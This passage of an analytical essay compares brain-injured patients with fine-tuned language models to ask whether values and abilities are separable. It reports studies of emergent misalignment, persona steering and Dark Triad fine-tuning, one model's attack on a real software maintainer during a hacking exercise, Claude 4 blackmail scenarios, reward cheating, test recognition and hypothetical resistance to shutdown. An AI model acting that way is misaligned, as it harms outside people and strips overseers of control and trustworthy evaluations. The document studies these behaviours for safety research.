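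These numbers apply only if nobody chose the two patients for their symptoms. EVR became famous because his symptoms were striking, and selecting striking cases greatly weakens the evidence. Suppose that neurologists examine 1,000 independent pairs of patients and publish any pair with opposite impairments. If there is only one system, they still have about a 63% chance of finding at least one such pair by luck, and if there are two, they are almost certain to find one. The likelihood ratio for "somebody has reported a double dissociation" is therefore only about 1.6, which is weak evidence for two systems. The frequency of the pattern among unselected patients is much more informative, so registries like the one that Gläscher and colleagues used provide better evidence than a collection of remarkable cases.

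The comparison also leaves out the kind of system Plaut built. Davies warns that evidence favouring separate systems over one rival may not favour them over others. Suppose dedicated parts for values and abilities would produce opposite impairments with probability 0.0505, and two shared parts, each contributing unequally to both, would do so with probability 0.04. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.3. A double dissociation could therefore make a single undivided intelligence very implausible but give almost no reason to prefer dedicated parts to shared ones.

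The two theories do make different predictions about severe damage. If values have their own part, an injury could destroy it completely and leave every ability intact. If the parts are shared, the more a patient's concern for others declines, the more some abilities should decline too. EVR's excellent test scores seem to favour dedicated parts, but such tests barely measure the abilities that would be at risk, such as thinking through a sequence of future events. Many vmPFC patients have trouble with this, which slightly favours shared parts, although their injuries may simply have been large enough to damage two neighbouring circuits.

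## Language models retrained on narrow data: what changes in conduct and what in ability

AI researchers can make copies of a *language model*, a neural network that has learned to write from a huge amount of text. They train each copy further on its own small set of examples (*fine-tuning*) and give every copy the same tests. Neurologists can't run the similar experiment of copying a healthy brain and injuring only one copy, so no patient allows such a direct test of the component claim, that separate parts of a mind carry its values and its abilities.

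Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by training GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests paired with code that contained security flaws. *Nature* published a version of their work in 2026. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the retrained model praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to programming. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley's team had selected, but only 6% of the time on a set of 48 that they had fixed in advance.

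Betley's group also trained a copy on the same flawed code but changed the requests to present it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. Since the code was nearly identical, the misalignment apparently came from what the code implied about whoever wrote it. This result may depend on the model, however. When Nadaf repeated the comparison in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, the copies trained on "educational" code gave at least as many misaligned answers (4.5% to 8.0%) as the others (1.8% to 5.2%).

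In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. A copy of GPT-4o trained on bad car advice, when asked for quick ways to make money, suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on good advice about the same subjects did not produce the effect. The effect was just as strong in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so it can't simply be the loss of a trained habit of refusing.

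### Whether the models lost ability

A model that recommends a dangerous brake repair might have lost knowledge of how brakes work. To check for such losses, Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, trained copies of four models on either flawed or secure code. They asked each version Betley's eight questions 30 times, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, how well they fit human values) and for coherence.

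| Model | Alignment: original | secure code | flawed code | Coherence: original | secure code | flawed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 | 99.2 | 95.5 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 | 99.5 | 98.4 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 | 98.8 | 45.6 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 | 96.7 | 76.7 | 42.5 |

Training on flawed code lowered alignment in every model, but it hardly affected coherence in GPT-4o. Qwen3 became much less coherent, but training on secure code reduced its coherence slightly more, so the flaws in the code don't explain the drop. In GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5, flawed code reduced coherence much more than secure code did.

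Two rows of the table show the pattern that Alice and Brian lacked, in which each model does better than the other on one measure. GPT-4o and Qwen3 began with nearly identical scores. After GPT-4o was trained on flawed code and Qwen3 on secure code, GPT-4o was far more coherent (95.8 against 45.6) but less aligned (67.7 against 82.1). A single declining resource can't easily explain both differences. But coherence is a poor measure of intelligence. A model that answers a personal question with code will score badly on coherence even if it has lost no knowledge. Costa and Vicente excluded a fifth model, DeepSeek-V3.1, because it answered most questions with code.

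None of the four models showed a statistically detectable loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, after training on flawed code. GPT-4o and Qwen3 each scored about 2.3 percentage points lower, but with only 228 questions, the test could have missed a real decline of that size. The misaligned GPT-4o got all 300 answers right on a simple task of looking up numbers in a table.

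Retraining did impair a more specialised ability, answering in character. Costa and Vicente told the models to play 100 characters, such as a Himalayan tour guide, and to rate their agreement with moral statements from 0 to 5. The original GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its ratings, compared with 48% for the copy retrained on secure code and 73% for the misaligned copy, which was retrained on flawed code. When the misaligned copy rated the same statement as the same character more than once, its ratings differed by at least four points for 109 of the 3,000 pairings of character and statement. This happened for two pairings with the secure-code copy and none with the original.

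Costa and Vicente conclude that harmful training damages the mechanism a model uses to keep characters distinct. If so, emergent misalignment is partly a loss of ability, and the misaligned models resemble the patients with vmPFC damage whose preferences wavered. The models also don't seem much like a consistently malicious character. When they answered without a role, most still rated care and fairness highly, whereas the original models rated them low when told to play a toxic character. But training on secure code also made the models' ratings much less stable, so the harmful examples account for only some of the instability.

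### Persona features

Each layer of a language model represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers. A *direction* is a particular pattern of increases and decreases across that list. In *steering*, researchers strengthen or weaken the pattern while the model runs and see how its answers change, which is a more precise intervention than any brain injury.

Wang and colleagues looked for directions that became more active in GPT-4o after training on bad advice. They selected the ten, out of 2.1 million candidates, that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned copies suppressed such answers. Many of the other nine relate to sarcasm or satire.

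The researchers limited the steering so that at most 10% of the answers became incoherent. This keeps the model intelligible, but it is a much weaker check on ability than a benchmark such as MMLU. Coherent answers don't show that other abilities are intact, since a person can speak in clear sentences and still be unable to plan a week.

Nadaf found a similar structure in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful training. The model read the same passage after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and again after one describing the speaker as cautious. Since the passage didn't change, the difference in the model's activations had to come from how it represented the speaker. The differences for four unrelated subjects, including programming, overlapped about 657 times as much as random directions would.

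Adding this "persona" pattern to the original model at increasing strength raised the share of misaligned answers from zero to 45.4%, while at least 98% of its answers stayed coherent. Blocking the pattern throughout training on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Blocking a random pattern of the same size left the rate at 27.5%.

Blocking the pattern after training was much less effective, removing only about 36% of the misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) similarly reports that removing one persona direction from a model trained on bad medical advice cut broad misalignment from about 21% to 10%. The pattern seems to matter more for acquiring the bad character than for expressing it later. Cases of early and late frontal injury suggested a similar difference between acquiring moral knowledge and keeping it.

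These interventions had side effects. In one experiment, Nadaf prevented training from altering the weights most involved in the persona. Misalignment fell somewhat, but the model's score for portraying a capable villain on request also dropped, from 9.31 to 3.50. An equivalent restriction on random weights left that score at 9.56. Nadaf also tried to remove the disposition to behave badly while sparing the ability to depict someone who does, but the ability declined more than the disposition.

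This result illustrates the shared-substrate objection in a language model. A novelist needs to understand a murderer without becoming one, but in this model the understanding and the tendency were hard to separate. The failure to separate them doesn't prove that they are inseparable, because the test was not very sensitive and the edits may have missed the relevant weights. All of these results also come from one fairly small model.

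### Training on psychopathic answers

In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried to give models the human personality traits known as the *Dark Triad*, which are psychopathy, narcissism (grandiosity and self-importance) and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). They trained seven models to give the highest-scoring answers on standard questionnaires for these traits. The smallest training set had 36 items. They then gave the models other tests, some of which 318 people had also taken.

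| | Original models | Trained on psychopathy items |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy, on a different questionnaire (1–5) | 2.16 | 3.58 |
| Freedom from pleasure in others' suffering (1–5) | 4.64 | 2.89 |
| Self-rated understanding of others' feelings (1–5) | 3.62 | 3.84 |
| Approval of harm without a good justification | 22.3% | 50.2% |
| Selfish lies told, out of 3 | 1.03 | 1.53 |

The models' resemblance to the popular picture of the psychopath, who understands people perfectly well but doesn't care about them, rests partly on the models' self-reports in the third row. People with psychopathic traits do slightly worse than others when psychologists test their understanding of people. The experiment also left out the gambling and strategy games that the human participants played, because those games require many rounds of feedback. It therefore did not test whether the models could still learn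 from losses, which psychopathic offenders and many frontal patients have trouble doing.

Training a model for psychopathy, narcissism or Machiavellianism tended to raise its scores on all three traits. Models trained on psychopathy or narcissism items scored higher for Machiavellianism than for the trait they had been trained on. Training on the opposite answers to the same questionnaires lowered the scores below their original level.

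*Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (Milano and Marocco, 2026) reports more distinct results from a different kind of training. Milano and Marocco trained models to respond to everyday situations, such as a friend cancelling plans, by choosing one of four numbered responses. One group learned to choose depressive responses and another to choose paranoid ones. Although the models only had to give a number during training, it also changed how they completed sentences such as "I feel…", and the two groups developed partly different tendencies. This is close to a double dissociation between two kinds of outlook, but it doesn't show whether outlook and ability are separate.

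### Why the spread of bad conduct cuts both ways

Training GPT-4o on flawed code made its conduct much worse but barely changed its coherence or its MMLU score. This is close to the imagined case of an honest taxi driver who becomes crooked but still knows the streets. It is better evidence for the component claim than EVR's case, because the researchers could compare the retrained model with the original and with a copy given the same amount of training on harmless code.

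But the training examples contained no bank robberies. If a model had a separate setting for each of its values, bad car advice should have changed only its attitude to cars. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, some of them malicious. Bad advice is more likely to come from a malicious character, so training on it makes the model imitate that character more, including the character's other habits. If so, a model's values are organised much as a person's are, and changing one tends to change the rest.

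The character's description of itself can also change. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or flawed code, and then on correct answers or code. Across 15 versions of the models, harmful conduct correlated closely with the intentions the models stated (.90) and with how harmful they rated themselves (.79). Wrong trivia changed the models more than flawed code did. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmful conduct averaged 0.71 after wrong trivia and 0.39 after flawed code. Stated harmful intentions averaged 0.92 and 0.19, and self-rated harmfulness averaged 0.62 and 0.36.

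Models can take on more than one bad character. Wang and colleagues found that steering towards the toxic persona led to more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors, while steering towards satire could produce factual errors. Models trained on flawed code were more likely to mention wanting control, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice.

The orthogonality thesis still seems compatible with values that come as a package. The same network, with much the same knowledge, can act as a helpful assistant or as a crook, so its knowledge doesn't seem to determine which one it will be. But both characters are familiar from human writing, while the thesis covers more or less any goal, including counting grains of sand. These experiments provide little evidence that a model could adopt a goal so unlike those of the people whose text it learned from.

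### Saying that an attack is harmful and attacking anyway

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. It acted outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

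Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that belief explained the attack. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces its working record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, inserted up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and let Mythos 5 continue from there in a simulation with no internet access. Separately, they asked it about the situation.

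With about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise, but with all 16 it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in only three of 25 runs. The direct prohibition evidently affected its conduct far more than the knowledge that an attack would hurt someone.

This looks like moral knowledge without motivation, the combination that Roskies attributed to patients with acquired sociopathy. Kennett and Fine's objection also applies here, because answering a question about an attack is different from judging one's own next step. The models Järviniemi and colleagues tested mentioned possible harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked. As with EVR, the situation itself may not prompt knowledge that a question easily elicits.

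When Mythos 5 did consider whether the maintainer was simulated, it often reasoned badly. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers use such files too. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found, in any model, favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 made more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, probably driven by a tendency to complete the assigned task. If they are right, the model's goal affected how well it weighed evidence, so its values and ability were not independent in this case.

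Mythos 5 also pursued its goal more competently than most of the patients did. In a further 100 simulated scenarios, it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider 60% of the time, and when it didn't, the main reason it gave was a practical obstacle. This comes close to meeting Armstrong's test for having a goal. The model had an ordinary goal, to finish an exercise that people had given it, but other people's interests restrained it unusually little, as with B.W., the boy who schemed his way to a mobile phone. Later Anthropic models attacked far less often, but they more often suspected that they were taking an alignment test, which makes the improvement hard to interpret.

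### How far retraining resembles an injury

Neuropsychologists assume that damage adds nothing new to a mind, but fine-tuning teaches a model something. Fine-tuning is more like the medication that gave some Parkinson's patients a compulsion to gamble, and it can be just as reversible. Wang and colleagues returned a misaligned GPT-4o almost entirely to normal with 120 examples of secure code. Steering is even more like a drug because its effect lasts only while researchers apply it.

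Finding a persona direction does not show that a model has a separate part for values. A direction is a pattern across units that also have other functions, and damage to Plaut's network affected two functions differently even though neither had a separate part.

The usual scoring method exaggerates how well ability survives. Nadaf, following Betley's group, counted an answer as misaligned only if it was also reasonably coherent, and Wang and colleagues replaced incoherent answers with new ones. This sensibly avoids counting gibberish as malice, but it also selects for answers in which ability is preserved. Similarly, a neurologist who studied callousness only in patients who could still hold a sensible conversation would find that callous patients can converse normally. The coherence scores in the table above are more informative because they include the incoherent answers.

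MMLU has much the same weakness as the IQ tests that EVR passed, since the examiner chooses every problem and knowledge acquired earlier can keep the score high. A retrained model could still do well on it after losing the ability to keep to a plan for several hours, notice that a strategy has stopped working, or predict how someone will react. The instability that Costa and Vicente found when their models played characters suggests that such losses can occur while ordinary test scores stay high. Researchers could test for them by giving the misaligned copy and the secure-code copy the same long, harmless project, such as organising a conference on a fixed budget, and comparing how well each completes it.

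## What the patients imply about how values generalize in trained AI

Fine-tuning on bad examples changes a model, much as an injury or a drug changes a patient. The generalization claim instead concerns an unchanged model whose skills hold up in an unfamiliar situation but whose intended values do not.

### Why abilities might carry further than values

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicts that this will happen abruptly and on a large scale. He expects some AI system to become good at fields such as physics and bioengineering without much training in them, and to stop behaving well at the same time. He calls this a "sharp left turn". In his example, a company trains an AI in many video games. The AI learns to pursue goals that people describe in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly, so the company concludes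 that alignment is easy. Then the AI's abilities grow far beyond the games. It still avoids wishful thinking, a habit it also learned in training, because accurate beliefs help with any task. But it no longer lets people shut it down, because staying on helps it achieve almost any goal.

Soares's explanation is that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, just as counting apples and counting coins teach the same arithmetic, but nothing similar pulls a system towards the goals its makers intended. Experience corrects errors of ability but not errors of value. A delivery robot with an inaccurate map will keep reaching dead ends until it revises the map. If a robot has learned to value signed receipts, when its makers wanted it to value delivered parcels, it may discover that forging signatures is quicker. It gets more receipts that way, so nothing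 prompts it to change its values.

Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Hunger and sexual pleasure helped our ancestors spread their genes, but when humans became clever enough to pursue that end deliberately, they invented condoms instead. Their abilities did extend to new tasks, and they reached the moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. This is only one example, though, and Soares accepts that engineers have a better chance than natural selection because they can foresee the problem and adjust the training. His prediction is also hard to test in advance. He doesn't count a model's correct answers to moral questions as evidence against it, and he thinks people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late.

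The clinical cases support Soares less than they seem to. EVR and the psychopathic players in Blair's points game kept making harmful mistakes that they should have learned from the consequences to avoid. An agent learns from feedback only if it registers a loss as bad and that influences its next choice, so learning from reality depends on valuation. An AI whose valuation worked properly but had the wrong target would not have this problem. B.W., the boy who schemed for a phone and a scooter, is the closest human example of such an agent, though his schemes also got him arrested.

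On Blair's account, other children's tears do correct a healthy child's values, which is a problem for Soares. Soares could reply that tears have this effect only on a creature that already finds them unpleasant, and that an AI won't find them unpleasant unless somebody builds it to.

### Why values might carry just as far

Beren Millidge takes the opposite view in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). One of his arguments is based on a common method for training language models. A *reward model* learns to score a language model's answers as people would, and the language model then learns to give answers that score well. The reward model is often just a small network, or even a single layer, on top of a large language model. Millidge infers that judging what is good is fairly easy for a system that already understands the world.

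He also argues that judging is generally easier than doing. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and saying whether an imagined future would be good is easier than bringing it about. A judge who is unsure about something unfamiliar can assume it is bad, to be safe, but an agent who is unsure how to reach a goal still has to find a way. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are good at getting it.

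These arguments are mostly about recognising what is good, and the patients show that someone can do that without pursuing it. EVR's moral knowledge carried over to cases he had never met, but his conduct still failed. The young child is a poor example too, because she may want another child's toy just as much in any playground, and that isn't the value her parents are trying to teach her. Millidge concedes part of this when he writes that he doesn't completely understand how to instil values in an agent, and that an agent trained to earn high scores may find bad answers that the reward model scores highly.

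In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, traces the dispute partly to different assumptions about supervision. If people keep checking an AI's work, they can correct its values in ways that feedback from the world doesn't. An AI that works alone for years gets no such correction. Byrnes is mostly pessimistic.

### Byrnes on where kindness comes from

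Byrnes makes his own argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He asks how an AI could run an innovative company for years or invent a new science. Random actions would never achieve this, so something must select the right ones, and he thinks only two explanations work in practice.

An AI may have goals and search for actions that achieve them. *Reinforcement learning*, in which a system becomes more inclined to do whatever earned it a high score, tends to produce agents of this kind. Byrnes argues that they are ruthless by default, because they use whatever works. An agent trained to make someone happy might drug him, and one trained not to lie might learn only to avoid getting caught. Human brains also learn from reward, but evolution gave people social instincts that make most of them care about others. An AI built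 on the same principles would lack that concern unless its designers supplied an equivalent of those instincts, which Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to do.

The other explanation is imitation. Byrnes thinks language models get nearly all their abilities from predicting what people write. Most people aren't ruthless, so he exempts today's language models from his argument, but he doesn't expect the exemption to last. He imagines sealing millions of AIs in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, then opening it in the hope that they have developed new sciences, much as humans have since the Stone Age without any outside teacher. The AIs would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that it would have to depend on what achieves results, and that over the centuries this would dilute whatever kindness they had picked up from human writing.

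Some of the research on psychopathy fits Byrnes's view of kindness. Decety's prisoners, whose brains responded normally only when they imagined being injured themselves, look like ordinary learners with a weak social drive. In the dispute over whether psychopathic people have damaged brain mechanisms or intact ones with unusual settings, Byrnes's account is closer to the second view. Patients with early frontal injuries fit his account less well, because they also learned poorly from consequences to themselves, so the damage can't have removed only a social drive. The word "sociopath" is also misleading, because the AI Byrnes describes would be patient and competent, and would resemble people with high psychopathy scores only in its indifference.

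Several commenters on the essay doubted that language models must become ruthless as they improve. One pointed out that developers already use more and more reinforcement learning on these models, and that the resulting agents might pursue outcomes but keep humanlike goals because they started as imitations of people. Human inventors can be both effective and fairly kind, so a good enough imitation of one should be too. Byrnes replied that a model can imitate Joe before and after a month of studying mathematics, but can't imitate the learning that changed him well enough to invent a field nobody has written about.

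Another commenter thought that developers could keep training a model's character while it learned, and that the model would interpret new experiences in light of its existing values, as people do. This commenter put the chance of ending up with nice AIs above 50%. The commenter also doubted that imitation and the pursuit of outcomes were the only options, since people also learn from events that merely surprise them.

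Recent models provide some evidence for Byrnes's view of reinforcement learning, but they also weaken his exemption. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. These are language models, so learning from human writing evidently doesn't guarantee restraint once developers add other kinds of training. But cheating on a task is much less extreme than not caring whether people live or die. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help show how much of the cheating comes from reinforcement learning.

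### From brains to models

Premise 7 of the argument from patients applied the clinical findings to trained AI systems. That step requires at least four assumptions:

1. Models get their values from much the same sources as people do.
2. They keep values and abilities as separate as a brain does.
3. Something keeps correcting their values while they are in use.
4. A new situation affects a model as an injury affects a brain.

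Children and language models get their values from quite different sources. Babies have evolved drives, such as hunger and a dislike of pain, before they know any moral rules. A language model starts with no drives and learns about kindness from the same text, and through the same kind of adjustment to its connections, as it learns grammar and programming. It therefore lacks the inborn response to other people's distress that an injury can cut off in a child while the child's vocabulary goes on developing.

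Training on human writing may supply a substitute. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso as saying that such training produces something that "understands human values fairly innately now". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, goes further and writes that models inherit humanlike motivations from this training. The patients are a reason not to infer the motivation Amodei describes from the moral knowledge Garriga-Alonso describes.

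It is hard to say whether models keep values and abilities as separate as brains do, because the degree of separation is unclear in both. Steering a model's persona can change its conduct while its answers stay coherent, but Nadaf's attempt to remove a bad disposition also damaged the model's ability to portray a villain.

People and models differ most in how they can be corrected during use. A healthy man who moves abroad and offends his neighbours will feel their disapproval and probably adjust, because his reward system works all his life. A language model's connections normally stay fixed once a company releases it, and it receives no reward while it works. It can respond to a complaint within a conversation, but the complaint doesn't affect how it treats the next user. A model is therefore less able than a person to recover from a value that generalizes badly. Its values are also less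 likely to drift, as a salesman's might if his commissions gradually made him dishonest.

The fourth assumption is the weakest, because a new situation leaves the model unchanged. The human counterpart would be a healthy person in strange circumstances, such as an honest clerk who suddenly controls a country's treasury. One commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* says that even people who aren't sociopaths are often ruthless when they have a lot of power. Studies of how power changes people would bear on the claim more directly than studies of brain damage.

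The patients are a better guide to what happens when somebody interferes with a model or its training.

| Patients | What happened to them | Closest change to a model |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal damage in early childhood | Moral lessons had little effect from the start | Weaken or leave out a training signal |
| Frontal damage in adulthood | An injury changed someone who already had moral knowledge | Fine-tune a finished model or remove a pattern of activity |
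| Dopamine agonists | A drug strengthened a desire while they took it | Steer the model while it runs |
| Auto-activation deficit | They answered well but started almost nothing | Give a capable model no task |

Early brain damage is only an approximate match for a gap in a model's training. An injured child hears the usual lessons but can't make normal use of them, while a model with a training gap never gets the lessons. McClelland and Lupyan produced both handicaps in their network, the first by removing connections and the second by hiding word endings, and the results were different.

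If the comparison with early and late injuries is right, a fault in early training should distort what the model learns later, while a late change should be easier to reverse. Some evidence supports this. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), models were trained on documents about their intended character before the training that taught them how to behave. Two models trained on different documents could learn different values from identical later training. By contrast, Wang and colleagues easily undid most of the harm from a late round of bad training.

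### Training that carried over and training that did not

Researchers can measure how well values generalize by training a model in one setting and testing it in another. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, because the company's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people in fictional scenarios. In one scenario, the model reads company emails showing that a man called Kyle is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. Other scenarios tested whether the model would sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

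The researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often each gave in to temptation. They counted the material in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Training material | Tokens | Gave in |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting them with good ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
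| Advising users about ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice resembled the test much less than the other material did. In the advice, a user could reach a reasonable goal only by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and the model talked the problem through. In the test, the model faced the dilemma itself and could act by sending emails. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out that step, the model gave in 19% of the time.

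Practice at resisting temptation did not carry over nearly as well. It improved results on the test but not on separate, broader audits. Anthropic had used this kind of practice for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model.

In another experiment, training only on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training was designed to reward harmless behaviour, so it doesn't test Byrnes's prediction about agents that learn from results. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that encourage cheating.

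EVR's sound moral answers didn't help him run his own life, whereas the advice training succeeded in Claude. Kennett and Fine distinguished judging other people from judging one's own next step, and training Claude on the first improved the second. But a gap between answers and conduct can remain in models too. Mythos 5 presumably had similar training, since Anthropic had used these methods on every Claude model from Opus 4.5 onwards, yet its answers about harm did not match its conduct.

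The original blackmail may be weak evidence that Claude 4's abilities generalized further than its values. Kutasov and colleagues blame a gap in the training. Nearly all of the model's harmlessness training consisted of conversations, while in the test it used tools to act on its own. But its skill with tools presumably came from practice with tools. If so, its abilities didn't have to generalize to this setting, because they had been trained in it. A fairer comparison would train both abilities and values in the same range of situations and then test both in a new one.

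Claude's good conduct also seems to have been tied partly to the character called Claude. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a different name, and even after reading about the constitution, models described "Claude's" beliefs differently from their own. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model without enough relevant training falls back on acting like the AIs in stories it has read, many of which are about AIs that misbehave.

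Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), from the same company, gave a gloomier assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He offers this as a general judgment, without experimental rates to compare with the earlier results. It is compatible with those results because Kutasov and colleagues tried many sets of training material and highlighted those that worked best, while Lindsey seems to be describing what usually happens.

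Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. This makes good test results harder to interpret, since a model that behaves well might have the intended values or might have recognised the test without writing that down.

These findings support the modest form of the generalization claim, that abilities *can* carry over while values do not. They count against the idea that values can't be made to generalize. They provide little evidence for or against Soares's sharp left turn, because the tests involved unfamiliar situations but not a sudden leap in ability.

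### What separability would predict

Even if engineers found that a model's values and abilities were in separate parts, they would not know whether those values would still guide its behavior in new situations. A company could attach two separate filters to a chatbot, one that blocks credit card numbers and one that blocks a list of English insults. The first will probably work in languages the company never tested, because card numbers look much the same everywhere, but the second will miss insults written in Finnish.

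Values that are bound up with abilities also may or may not carry over well to new situations. A British driver's habit of keeping left is part of how she handles every junction, and it will mislead her in France. A good scientist's honesty about data is part of her skill too, because she can't discover much while fooling herself, but it will probably survive a move from chemistry to economics. In emergent misalignment, bad values generalize widely, and a model trained to give bad advice about car repairs can end up suggesting bank robbery.

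Separability predicts how much changing a value would disrupt the rest of the model. If a value separate from the model's capabilities failed, engineers could replace it without retraining the rest of the model, though anyone with access could remove it just as easily. Changing a value entangled with those capabilities would probably weaken some of them.

The variety of the training seems to be a better guide to whether a value will carry over. In one experiment, Kutasov and colleagues took ordinary conversations in which a user asked for something harmful, varied the background instructions, and added descriptions of tools that were no use for the request. Models trained on a mixture that included these conversations improved faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests, even though they had never needed to use a tool. There is no reason to expect this change to make the models' values more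 separate from their abilities.
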